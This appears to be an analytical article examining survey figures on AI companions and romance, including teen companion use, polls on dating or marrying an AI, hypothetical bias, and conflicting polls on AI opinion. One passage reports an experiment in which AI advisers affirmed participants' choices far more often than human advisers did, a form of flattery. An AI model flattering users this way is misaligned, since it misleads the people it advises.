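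A newsletter from The Harris Poll repeated a claim with even looser wording, that one in five high school students have had an AI romance or know someone who has. If only 1% of students had had one, and each student knew 20 others well enough to hear about it, the chance that at least one of those 21 people had had an AI romance would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. The result is therefore compatible with a true figure of 1%.

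Age explains another part of the spread. In the Wheatley Institute's first survey, 31% of men and 23% of women aged 18 to 30 had chatted with a simulated partner, compared with 15% of older men and 10% of older women. The sample included an extra 1,000 young adults, which seems to have raised the overall figure. If about 47% of the sample was young, as the extra recruits imply, the group rates combine to give the published overall figure of 19%. Weighting young adults down to their true share, a little over a fifth, gives about 16%.

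The two surveys of young adults in the table differ less than they appear to. Respondents to the Wheatley Institute's second survey chose from a four-point scale running from "never" to "often", and Willoughby and colleagues assume that "often" means at least monthly. That survey's sample also included no single people. Some of the apparent age gap may be false, because bogus respondents on opt-in panels often claim to be young.

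Differences between panels are harder to isolate because no two of these surveys used the same question. The clearest comparison is between the Wheatley Institute's 16%, after the age correction, and the 6.4% and 4% from panels recruited partly or wholly at random. Different wording could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The Wheatley Institute's second survey used attention checks, which bogus respondents usually pass, and found that another 34% of partnered young adults had at least experimented with an AI romantic companion. Adding the 15% brings the total to about half, well above the rate for all young adults in the report a year earlier.

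Elon University's 2.4% also came from an opt-in panel, so such panels do not always give high figures. Its respondents ticked items on a list instead of answering yes or no, which may have limited the tendency to say yes whatever the question. YouGov also screens its respondents more thoroughly than most firms do.

Pew's figures on general chatbot use make the 28% look even less plausible. In early 2025, only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. If Vantage Point were right, about five people would have had an AI romance for every six who had tried ChatGPT. Character.ai, an app for chatting with invented characters, was second on Vantage Point's list of systems with which people claimed some kind of relationship. A year later, Pew found that 3% of adults used it.

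### How many false answers it would take

If Verasight's 6.4% were the true share, the inflation formula for bogus respondents shows how many Vantage Point would have needed to reach 28%. Suppose that all of them said yes:

0.2816 = (1 − b) × 0.064 + b

Bogus respondents would have to make up about 23% of the sample (b = 0.2176/0.936) if all of them said yes, and 30% if only 80% of them did.

Both numbers are high but not unheard of. In Pew's unscreened opt-in sample from 2024, between 6% and 10% of people falsely claimed each of four rare experiences. Bogus answering at that rate would raise a true 6.4% to between 12% and 16%, again assuming 80% of bogus respondents say yes. Vantage Point removed people who left questions unanswered or wrote answers in obvious bad faith, but this would not catch someone who simply clicked through the survey.

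At the usual rate, bogus respondents would therefore explain perhaps a third of the gap between 6.4% and 28%. The rest could come from an unusually poor sample, from counting each ticked answer as a separate person, or from a definition broad enough to include a single flirtatious chat. The published data aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### People who hide it

Low figures may be wrong too, because people have reasons to hide an AI romance. In Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*, a survey from spring 2026, two in five single people aged 18 to 39 said they would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app, as did 51% of the women aged 18 to 24. Willoughby and colleagues found that 30% of regular users with a human partner said their partner knew nothing about their use. Of the frequent users who were hiding something, 69% said it was somewhat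 or extremely important that their partner not learn the full extent.

These people told a survey company what they had not told their partners, so people who hide an AI romance at home may still admit it on an anonymous web form. Members of Pew's panel may be less willing to admit it, because they know that Pew has their home address. Some people will also sincerely answer no, like Vantage Point's respondent who had sexual chats and called them "a thing".

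Shame alone, however, can't explain the gap between the surveys. If 28% were the true figure and Verasight got 6.4% because people lied, about 77% of those who had had an AI romance must have denied it to Verasight, while nearly all such people admitted it to Vantage Point in a similar online survey only months earlier. Verasight's question was also easier to say yes to in one respect, since it asked about an emotional connection and not a relationship.

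No survey has yet measured how many people deny having an AI romance, so any correction for denial is a guess. Chatbot logs avoid this problem but have others. If half of the people who use AI for romantic chat won't admit it, Elon University's 2.4% would rise to about 5%, slightly above Pew's figure for companionship of every kind. A reasonable estimate is that 2% to 5% of American adults have used AI for romance within the past few months.

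More people will have tried it at least once. Removing 6 to 10 points of false answers from the Wheatley Institute's age-corrected 16% leaves roughly 6% to 10%, which includes Verasight's 6.4%. A defensible estimate is that 5% to 10% of adults have ever had a romantic exchange with a chatbot or felt romantically attached to one. The share in a lasting relationship with an AI must be smaller. For adults under 30, Gallup's 10% in the past month is the best single figure, though it could be several points too high if the sample contained even a modest number of bogus respondents.

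## The claim that 72 percent of teenagers have used AI companions

In July 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for children's online safety, announced that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Its sample was far better than Vantage Point's. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a probability-based panel and 341 from an opt-in panel run by the company Prodege. NORC weighted the two groups together and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points.

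Bogus respondents probably had little effect on a figure this high. Even if they made up a tenth of the sample and 80 percent of them said yes, they would have raised it by less than a percentage point. The larger doubt is about how the teenagers understood the question.

### What counted as a companion

Common Sense Media defined AI companions for respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal. It said people could use them to chat about their day, their interests or anything else on their mind, talk through feelings, create a character with a chosen personality, or role-play with characters from shows, games and books. It named Character.AI and Replika as examples and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if people used them "as companions". It also told respondents that the survey was not about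 homework helpers, image generators or voice assistants that only answer questions.

This broad definition includes general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, and casual conversation as well as friendship and emotional support. A teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT about football could reasonably have said yes. Robb and Mann also warn that some respondents may have counted ordinary use, such as homework help, despite the instructions.

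Surveys of chatbot use suggest that many did. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers from fall 2025, in which 64% used AI chatbots. That is eight points lower than the share who had supposedly used a companion a few months earlier. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives higher figures. By March 2026, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot, or about 73% of all 13- to 17-year-olds. If 72% had already used a companion in 2025, practically every teenager who had tried a chatbot must have used one as a companion. Yet only 16% of the teenagers in Pew's survey had used a chatbot for casual conversation.

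### From trying one to relying on one

The 72% includes every teenager who had ever used a companion. Of all teenagers surveyed, 13% used one daily, 21% a few times a week and 18% a few times a month. Common Sense Media calls these 52% regular users. The rest of the 72%, another 20% of teenagers, used one less often, and some of them may have tried it only once.

Common Sense Media also asked teenagers how they used or viewed AI companions, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was "as a tool or program" (46%). Only 33% chose any of the social uses, the most common of which was practicing conversation (18%). Teenagers also used companions for emotional or mental health support (12%) and as a friend or best friend (9%). These two groups may overlap, so between 12% and 21% of teenagers used a companion for friendship or emotional support.

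Most users did not seem very attached. When Common Sense Media asked why they used companions, 30% said it was entertaining, 28% said they were curious about the technology, and fewer than one in ten said it helped them feel less lonely. About 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent more time with the AI, or about 4% of all teenagers.

### Figures that sound alike

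In a Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 12% of US teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Common Sense Media, which reported the 72%, also found 12% for emotional or mental health support. The exact match is partly luck, since each figure has a margin of error of two or three points, but it suggests that the headline figures differ because of the definitions used, not the samples. Pew's results for a single group of teenagers vary nearly as much, from 12% for emotional support or advice to 16% for casual conversation, 47% for fun and 64% for any use.

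Both 12% figures may be too low. Teenagers may hide behavior they think others would disapprove of, as Robb and Mann point out. Pew also recruited its teenagers through their parents, some of whom may have been nearby during the survey. The figures may also be out of date. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* describes two surveys by the research institute RAND. The share of adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November. Young adults may have raised both RAND figures. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, compared with 10% of all adults.

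Elon University's figure of 27% is the share of adult internet users who had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes: amusing themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, having company when lonely, discussing their feelings, role-playing and romantic chat. Amusement was the most common purpose, at 66% of this group. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of all adult internet users, had used AI for company when lonely.

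Elon University hasn't published how many people qualified through amusement alone. But 38% of those who qualified had asked for personal advice, so between 10% and 27% of adult internet users must have had at least one use more personal than amusement. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the part of the university that ran the survey, still described all 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. At least 47% of Pew's teenagers would be companion users under a similar definition with no time limit, because that many had used a chatbot for fun.

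The share of people who call AI a friend also depends on the answer options. Elon University asked the same 1,000 people two versions of the question. In one, 17% said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and the alternatives were "just a tool" and mostly a tool with some friendly conversation. In the other, 31% called AI a friend, and the alternatives were that it was not a friend or that it was more complicated than that.

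Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The 68% is more than five times Pew's 12% for "emotional support or advice", probably because it includes advice on any subject, such as fixing a bicycle. Gault also writes that 33% "had an AI companion", which suggests a lasting relationship, whereas using AI as a companion might mean a single conversation. The 33% is also for all 16 countries combined, and young people in the United States, Canada and Britain use AI less than those in the other countries.

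Two European surveys also used broad categories. AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) reports that about 40% of young people in England turn to AI for "advice, support or company", a category that combines three different uses. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in four countries have discussed "intimate or personal" matters with a chatbot.

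Common Sense Media found in 2026 that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. News reports sometimes combine chatbot and companion use into one figure for this age group. Such a figure can't show how many have used a companion, because it includes children who have only used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

| Survey | Population | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 (Robb and Mann) | US, ages 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
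| The same | The same | Any social use of a companion | 33% |
| The same | The same | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Pew, 2025 (McClain and colleagues) | US, ages 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND, Nov. 2025 (AAPP) | US adolescents and young adults | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Elon University, 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven uses, including amusement | 27% |
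| Gallup, 2026 (Gault) | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, ages 9 to 12 | Ever used a chatbot | 58% |

### From a press release to the Senate

Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior". In it, James Steyer, the organization's founder, warned of a generation replacing human connection. Robb and Mann concluded more cautiously that most teenagers approached companions pragmatically, not as substitutes for people.

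Some news outlets further overstated what the figure showed. The Christian Post's *Advocate warns against teen use of AI companions* reported that 72% "are already using" companions, when the figure covers anyone who had used one at least once. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* described a companion as a "virtual friend and/or romantic partner". Michigan Public's headline, *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), is further off, since only 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use. TechCrunch's *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds* explained that ChatGPT and Claude could count as companions, but gave the 13% who used companions daily as a share of regular users, when it is a share of all teenagers.

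At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI chatbots that September, Robbie Torney testified on behalf of Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and that over half used them regularly (Torney, 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

Torney's testimony defined companions more narrowly than the survey had, as chatbots whose main purpose is to meet social needs "such as companionship, romance, or mental health support". It counted ChatGPT only when people use it for emotional or mental health support. The teenagers had read the survey's definition, which also covered chatting about their day. A senator could reasonably have concluded that 72% of teenagers had turned to AI for companionship, romance or support, but the survey's figure for all social uses was 33%.

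Torney also told the senators that 7 in 10 teenagers used AI chatbots, a figure from an older survey. The two figures imply that companion users were about as common as chatbot users, which should have raised the question of how "AI companion" was defined.

Common Sense Media uses its research to argue for legislation. Its *AI Companions Decoded* supports several bills in California and New York to protect minors from AI companions, and recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. How many teenagers a bill would affect depends on how it defines a companion. A law limited to apps such as Replika would probably affect far fewer than 72%, but Robb and Mann do not break down use by platform, so legislators cannot work out how many fewer. A law covering all use of ChatGPT would affect most teenagers, including those who use it only for homework.

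### The case for a broad definition

Torney includes general-purpose chatbots because teenagers use them as companions too. Torney gives the example of Adam Raine, a teenager who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to use it for emotional support, and later died by suicide. A survey that asked only about dedicated companion apps would not have counted his use of ChatGPT. Torney also points out that Meta's chatbot appears on Instagram alongside messages from teenagers' real friends.

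Elon University's results for adults support this argument. Among people who had used AI in at least one of the survey's seven ways, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. When asked about the chatbot they used most, 54% said ChatGPT and 1% said Character.AI. Some of these people used AI only for amusement, but a survey that covered only companion apps would still miss most of the emotional use.

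Torney's argument is a good reason to count more products, but not more kinds of conversation. A survey can include ChatGPT and still ask specifically about friendship or emotional support.

### Exposure, dependence and harm

The 72% is most useful as a rough measure of how many teenagers have used AI that could act as a companion. Even Pew's lower figure for chatbots is a clear majority, so a safety failure in a popular chatbot could reach millions of teenagers. Torney's statement that millions of children use companions daily is plausible under the broad definition, since 13% of American teenagers is nearly 3 million people.

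Having used an AI companion is weak evidence of depending on one. In its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked AI users aged 9 to 17 how hard it would be to go without AI for a month. About 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. But the question covered all AI, including search summaries and writing assistants, and 85% of these children used AI for schoolwork. A child could have said it would be hard because of homework rather than attachment to a chatbot.

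Harm is even harder to measure. Robb and Mann found that 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though more than half of them said it had happened only once or twice. Discomfort isn't the same as harm, and a teenager may be harmed without feeling uncomfortable.

Two surveys link AI use to loneliness, which people may cite as evidence of harm. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Both organizations say that AI may make people lonelier or that lonely people may turn to AI, and Gallup adds that something else may explain the link.

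A third factor could produce the whole gap. Suppose that AI has no effect on loneliness, and that 80% of children who find it hard to make friends are lonely, compared with 20% of other children. If 55% of daily AI users find it hard to make friends, but only 20% of those who rarely or never use AI do, then 53% of the first group and 32% of the second will be lonely, almost exactly the percentages that Common Sense Media found. The real groups may differ less than those in this example, but a survey taken at one time can't rule this explanation out. Researchers could learn more by following the same children for several years to see whether the loneliness or the heavy AI use came first.

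## Surveys that ask whether people would date or marry an AI

Surveys that ask what people would do with AI can produce even higher figures than surveys that ask what they have done. Two widely repeated claims are that about 40% of adults would date an AI and that 80% of Generation Z (people born between 1997 and 2012) would marry one. These figures may be high partly because respondents don't have to act on their answers, a problem known as hypothetical bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a much larger survey that also asked about an imagined romance, the figure was 6%.

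### The 40% who would date an AI

Dexerto's *40% of adults say they’d date an AI chatbot* opens by crediting the figure to World, a network that scans people's irises to prove they are human. World's release about its survey gives no figure for willingness to date an AI. World reported in February 2025 that 26% of more than 90,000 people on its network had flirted with a chatbot, "either for fun or unknowingly", so the figure includes people who thought they were flirting with a person. World also reported that 90% wanted dating apps to verify that users are human, a service it offers.

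The 40% came from a different survey, which Dexerto mentions further down. Top10's *40% of People Would Consider Dating an AI Partner, Survey Says* (2024) describes a December 9, 2023 poll of 1,001 adults. Top10 recommends dating apps and earns commissions from brands on its site. The poll used SurveyMonkey Audience, the same opt-in panel as Vantage Point, and the answers were not weighted. Nearly 30% said they were open to dating an AI, another 11% said maybe, and 53% said no.

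Other answers in the poll suggest that many of the 40% were not very keen. When Top10 asked how people were willing to use AI in their dating lives, only 16% were ready for an AI lover. The idea of an AI partner made 51% feel "creeped out" and 15% feel excited.

### The 80% who would marry one

Joi AI, which sells AI companions, polled 2,000 people in April 2025, around the time it changed its name from EVA AI. According to NDTV's *GenZ Believes They Could Marry AI, Replace Human Connections* (2025), 80% of Gen Z respondents would marry an AI if it were legal. TechRadar's *Would you marry an AI?* reports that they would "consider" it, a much weaker claim. TechRadar's reporter asked Joi for details of the survey but had received no reply by publication. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which version is right or whether Joi polled its own customers.

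Bogus respondents alone could hardly have produced this figure. If 4% of genuine respondents said yes, bogus respondents would have to make up 79% of the sample, even if all of them said yes. An unusual sample or a leading question is a more likely explanation.

YPulse's *Would Gen Z marry an AI bot?* (2025) disputed the 80% figure soon after it appeared. YPulse, which researches young consumers, had found that 17% of people aged 18 to 24 agreed that they were interested in an AI or virtual girlfriend or boyfriend. Even that figure may be too high, because some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say. The 80% figure kept circulating, and *AI Relationships*, a post on the blog of the American standards body ANSI, presents it as the finding of "a study from Joi AI".

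Other companies have published similar figures. Norton, a maker of security software, found that 77% of current online daters would consider dating AI, according to PQ Magazine's *Are you ready to date AI?* Coach Foundation's *Would You Fall in Love with an AI* (2024) puts the share at 63.3% among 2,000 single Americans. Neither figure describes adults in general, since married people would presumably be less interested.

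### What YouGov found

In *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), YouGov asked 5,484 American adults on October 16, 2025, whether they "could ever have a romantic relationship with an AI chatbot companion". It appears that 81% answered "definitely not", 8% "probably not", 3% "probably" and 2% "definitely", while 1% already had such a relationship and 5% were unsure. The match between answers and percentages is inferred from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which asked 1,770 adults the same question a week later and got the same pattern of answers.

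In the second survey, "definitely not" rose from 81% to 87%, and the share who already had a relationship or thought they definitely or probably could fell from 6% to 3%. The margin of error on the six-point rise is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Answers to a companion question shifted the same way. In YouGov's *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025), 12% gave one of the three positive answers, compared with 6% a week later.

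The same company asked the same question twice in a month, and the positive answers halved. Before asking it the second time, the company had asked chatbot users whether they felt addicted to chatbots and whether chatbots made them "smarter or dumber". Those questions may have made people more sceptical, or the two samples may have differed in some way that weighting didn't correct.

Yahoo/YouGov's results by age do not suggest that Gen Z is especially willing. Only 4% of adults under 30 and 7% of those aged 30 to 44 answered positively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the younger group, 3% considered romantic relationships with chatbots acceptable, compared with 11% in the older group.

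A survey for the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* found that 7% of adults under 40 who were neither married nor living with a partner were open to a romance with an AI.

| Survey | Publisher or sponsor | Respondents | Wording (shortened) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joi AI, 2025 (NDTV) | Seller of AI companions | Gen Z, from a poll of 2,000 | Would marry an AI if it were legal | 80% |
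| Norton (PQ Magazine) | Maker of security software | Current online daters | Would consider dating an AI | 77% |
| Coach Foundation, 2024 | Coaching website | 2,000 single Americans | Open to dating an AI | 63% |
| Top10, 2023 | Site paid by the brands it lists | 1,001 adults | Open to dating an AI, including "maybe" | 40% |
| YPulse, 2025 | Youth research company | Ages 18 to 24 | Interested in an AI girlfriend or boyfriend | 17% |
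| Institute for Family Studies, 2024 | Organization that promotes marriage | Unpartnered adults under 40 | Open to a romance with an AI | 7% |
| YouGov, Oct. 16, 2025 | Polling company | 5,484 US adults | Could ever have a romance with a chatbot | 6% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, Oct. 23–27, 2025 | News outlet and polling company | 1,770 US adults | The same | 3% |

The four highest figures come from businesses with a commercial interest in the results. That doesn't make the figures false, but a company looking for publicity has good reason to ask a broad question and little reason to publish a dull answer. It is also easy to say you are "open to" something or "would consider" it, because you only have to not rule it out. YouGov's "could ever" is broad too, but its scale let people say how firmly they rejected the idea, and most chose the firmest option.

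### What people say and what they do

In the classic study of this gap, people acted more generously than they said they would. The sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses they visited refused to serve them. When LaPiere later wrote to the businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no.

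LaPiere's 1934 study has two weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerk at the desk had met two pleasant people traveling with a white professor. The second problem can also arise in surveys about AI. Someone asked about "a romantic relationship with an AI" may picture a robot spouse and say no, but later start flirting with a chatbot they had opened for some other reason.

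Economists study the gap between what people say they would do and what they do by asking some people what they would pay for an item, requiring others to actually pay, and dividing the first amount by the second. If people say they would pay $27 on average but actually pay $20, the ratio is 1.35. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined the results of 29 such studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three.

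Later reviews found smaller ratios. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), used only studies that asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way, and found a median ratio of 1.35 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, reports a ratio of two.

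Part of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios. Most of the ratios in Murphy and colleagues' results were modest, but some were enormous. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, for example, the median would be 1.35 but the mean would be 3.1. A reviewer could honestly report either a small bias or a large one, and neither number would be a good prediction for a sixth study.

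Psychologists have compared intentions with actions more directly, by asking people what they plan to do and checking later whether they did it. In a 2002 review, Paschal Sheeran found that typically 47% of people who intended to do something failed to do it, while 7% of those who didn't intend to do it did. The studies were mostly about health, such as exercising or going for cancer screening. People know what those activities involve and usually approve of them, so their stated intentions are probably a better guide to what they will do than a stated willingness to marry an AI.

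Two features of the AI questions make the answers less reliable. The first is that a false answer has no consequences for the respondent. A person who will have to pay for a juicer if they say yes has a reason to think about whether they want one. A person who tells Top10 they would date an AI doesn't have to spend an evening with one, pay for a subscription or tell their friends.

The other is unfamiliarity. People asked what they would pay for a cup of coffee can remember buying one, but people who have never used a companion app have to imagine it, and will probably leave out things that would matter in practice, such as boredom or embarrassment. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 42% of adults had never used any AI chatbot. Many of their answers may be non-attitudes, although "definitely not" could also express a settled view about what a relationship is.

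### Ways to reduce the bias

One remedy is to read people a short script, known as "cheap talk", before they answer. It explains that people tend to say they would pay more than they really do. In experiments published in 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found that such a script could bring hypothetical answers into line with real ones. When List tried a similar warning in sports card auctions, it removed the bias among ordinary collectors but not among experienced dealers.

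A warning also leads people to adjust their answers in a particular direction. This is reasonable for questions about payments, because researchers know that most people overstate what they would pay. But if some people understate their interest in AI because they find it embarrassing, a warning against overstating will make their answers less accurate.

Another method is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and count only the most certain. Patricia Champ and colleagues did this in 1997 with donations to an environmental project, and found that the most certain group was about as large as the group that gave money when actually asked to donate. YouGov's scale allows a rough version of this test. Although 5% of respondents thought they definitely or probably could have a romance with a chatbot, only 2% chose "definitely".

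The same approach would drop everyone who said maybe, reducing Top10's 40% to a little under 30%. That is still about fifteen times YouGov's 2%, so uncertain answers account for little of the gap. Follow-up questions about certainty also do not screen out bogus respondents, since someone who clicks "yes" without reading can click "very certain" as easily.

The most convincing remedy is to give people's answers real consequences. A researcher could offer people a choice between a month's subscription to a companion app and a few dollars in cash, and then provide whichever they chose. Varying the amount of cash would show how much people valued the app. This would reveal more than asking whether they were "open to the idea", but it would only measure willingness to try a product, which is far short of wanting a relationship with an AI. Some people would also refuse the app only because they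 didn't want the researcher to know they wanted it.

### Why people may understate their interest

Most research on hypothetical bias deals with people who say yes and then don't act. When nearly everyone says no, the people who say no and then change their minds may matter more. Suppose that Sheeran's rates applied to YouGov's October 16 survey. About half of the 5% who said "definitely" or "probably" would go on to have an AI romance (2.7% of adults). So would 7% of the 89% who said "definitely not" or "probably not" (6.2% of adults). Roughly seven in ten of the new romances would involve people who had said they wouldn't have one. The rates for AI romance are surely different, but even a small rate of change among such a large group would involve many people.

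Stigma gives people a reason to say they wouldn't date or marry an AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 83% of adults called a romantic relationship with a chatbot unacceptable. People may also disapprove of AI in general while using it for something specific. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that 47% of singles aged 18 to 39 viewed AI negatively in romantic relationships, yet about 64% said it helped with tasks such as improving a dating profile.

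Experience can change preferences too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, in which daily conversations with AI shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. The paper also reports that people who interacted with AI became more willing to choose it later, even if they hadn't chosen it the first time. If companion apps have a similar effect, a survey of people who have never tried one will underestimate how many would continue once they started.

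Blind tests have had similar results for writing and emotional support. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers rated AI-generated poems above poems by famous poets when they didn't know which were which, but gave poems lower ratings when told that an AI had written them. The same year, Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-written replies made people feel more "heard" than human replies did, but that labeling a reply as AI reduced the effect. A survey question about AI always includes the label, so it partly measures how people feel about it. For romance this may be the right thing to measure, since most people presumably care whether their partner is human.

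### Experiments with AI advice

Advice is easier to study than romance because researchers can give it to people and see what they do with it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT or another participant, or received no advice. The experiment involved 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

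Participants rated the AI advisers as far more trustworthy than the human ones. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, so if ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating for an AI adviser was higher than about 82% of the ratings for human advisers. But donations showed no statistically significant differences, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

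The result doesn't prove that AI advice had no effect. The published statistics imply that it could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1, compared with no advice. When the advisers recommended an amount, the two kinds also recommended nearly the same one, £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans, so people could have trusted the AI more without making a different decision.

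The high ratings may partly reflect flattery. Maier and colleagues found that 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of human advisers, and that participants saw the more agreeable advisers as less manipulative. When the researchers asked the AI directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, far more than it recommended in conversation.

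In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers. They preferred one that gave reasons matching their values but recommended a different decision over one that recommended the matching decision for other reasons. This preference weakened when they later picked advisers for new tasks. They were also more willing to ask an AI for advice on a task than to let it act for them, so a survey that asks whether people would "use AI" for something may combine two different answers.

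People may be bad at describing what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared preferences that participants wrote out for an AI with preferences inferred from their choices. As few as two choices predicted what people wanted as well as their written instructions did. Participants often misjudged which method was more accurate and picked the worse one. This is encouraging for researchers who can observe choices, but it suggests that rewording a survey question will fix only part of the problem.

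### Why no single correction works

Dividing all the survey figures by the same ratio from the payment studies would leave them just as far apart in proportion. With ratios of 1.35 and 3, Top10's 40% would become 30% or 13%, Joi's 80% would become 59% or 27%, and YouGov's 6% would become 4% or 2%. When Yahoo/YouGov repeated the question, positive answers halved, although the question was no less hypothetical. A correction factor of two is therefore no larger than the difference between two surveys by the same company.

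The ratios also compare amounts of money for the same item, whereas these surveys count people who accept a vaguely described idea. Payment studies mostly find that people overstate what they would pay, but for AI romance even the direction of the error is uncertain. The direction probably differs between a vendor's poll that invites people to be open-minded and a question that asks them to admit to something most of their neighbors consider unacceptable.

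To find a usable factor for converting survey answers about dating an AI into actual behavior, researchers would have to ask people whether they would do it, follow the same people for a year or two, and count how many did, including those who had said no. They can't do this for marriage while the law doesn't allow people to marry an AI.

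## Two 2025 polls that gave opposite pictures of American opinion on AI

Reputable pollsters can seem to contradict each other even when they ask about AI as it is today. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. That spring, the polling company Ipsos (2025) had found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. A reporter could use Pew's figures to describe a worried country or Ipsos' to describe a divided one, but both sets of figures can be right because the pollsters asked about different things in different ways.

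### The exact questions

Pew asked the same question about concern and excitement as in its 2026 survey. Ipsos asked people how much they agreed or disagreed with a statement.

| | Pew | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | June 9–15, 2025 | March 21–April 4, 2025 |
| American sample | 5,023 adults from a random panel | About 1,000 adults aged 18 to 74, online |
| Wording | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" | "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" |
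| Favorable | More excited than concerned: 10% | Agree: 42% |
| Unfavorable | More concerned than excited: 50% | Disagree: 41% |
| Other | Equally concerned and excited: 38% | Neither answer: 17% |

Ipsos publishes only the totals for "agree" and "disagree". In its *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), the "agree" total combined "very" and "somewhat", so the 42% probably includes some people who only somewhat agreed.

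### Feelings and verdicts

In the same Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans said AI products and services made them nervous and 38% said they made them excited, so an unusually enthusiastic sample can't explain Ipsos' result. When asked about their feelings, Ipsos' respondents leaned the same way as Pew's. The lean disappeared only when they weighed benefits against drawbacks, which is consistent because people can be nervous about AI and still think it does more good than harm.

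Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so people could agree with both statements. Pew asked people to compare their concern with their excitement, so someone who was very concerned and slightly excited counted only as concerned. This helps explain why 38% were excited in the Ipsos poll and 10% in the Pew poll.

But people don't always split evenly when a poll asks for a verdict instead of a feeling. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% of Pew's respondents rated AI's risks as high or very high, while only 25% said the same of its benefits. Pew asked about risks and benefits "for society as a whole", whereas Ipsos asked about products and services, which people mostly use because they find them useful. Pew's phrase "in daily life" is also broader, and could include things people never chose, such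 as fake videos or a program that rejects their job application.

The two polls agree better on trends. The share of Americans who agreed with Ipsos' statement rose from 37% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, which is about the largest change that chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size. Over the same period, concern in Pew's surveys barely changed.

### Experiments on the form of a question

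Pew's middle answer and Ipsos' agree-disagree format could also have affected the results. Researchers study such choices with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings. Because the halves are random, any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

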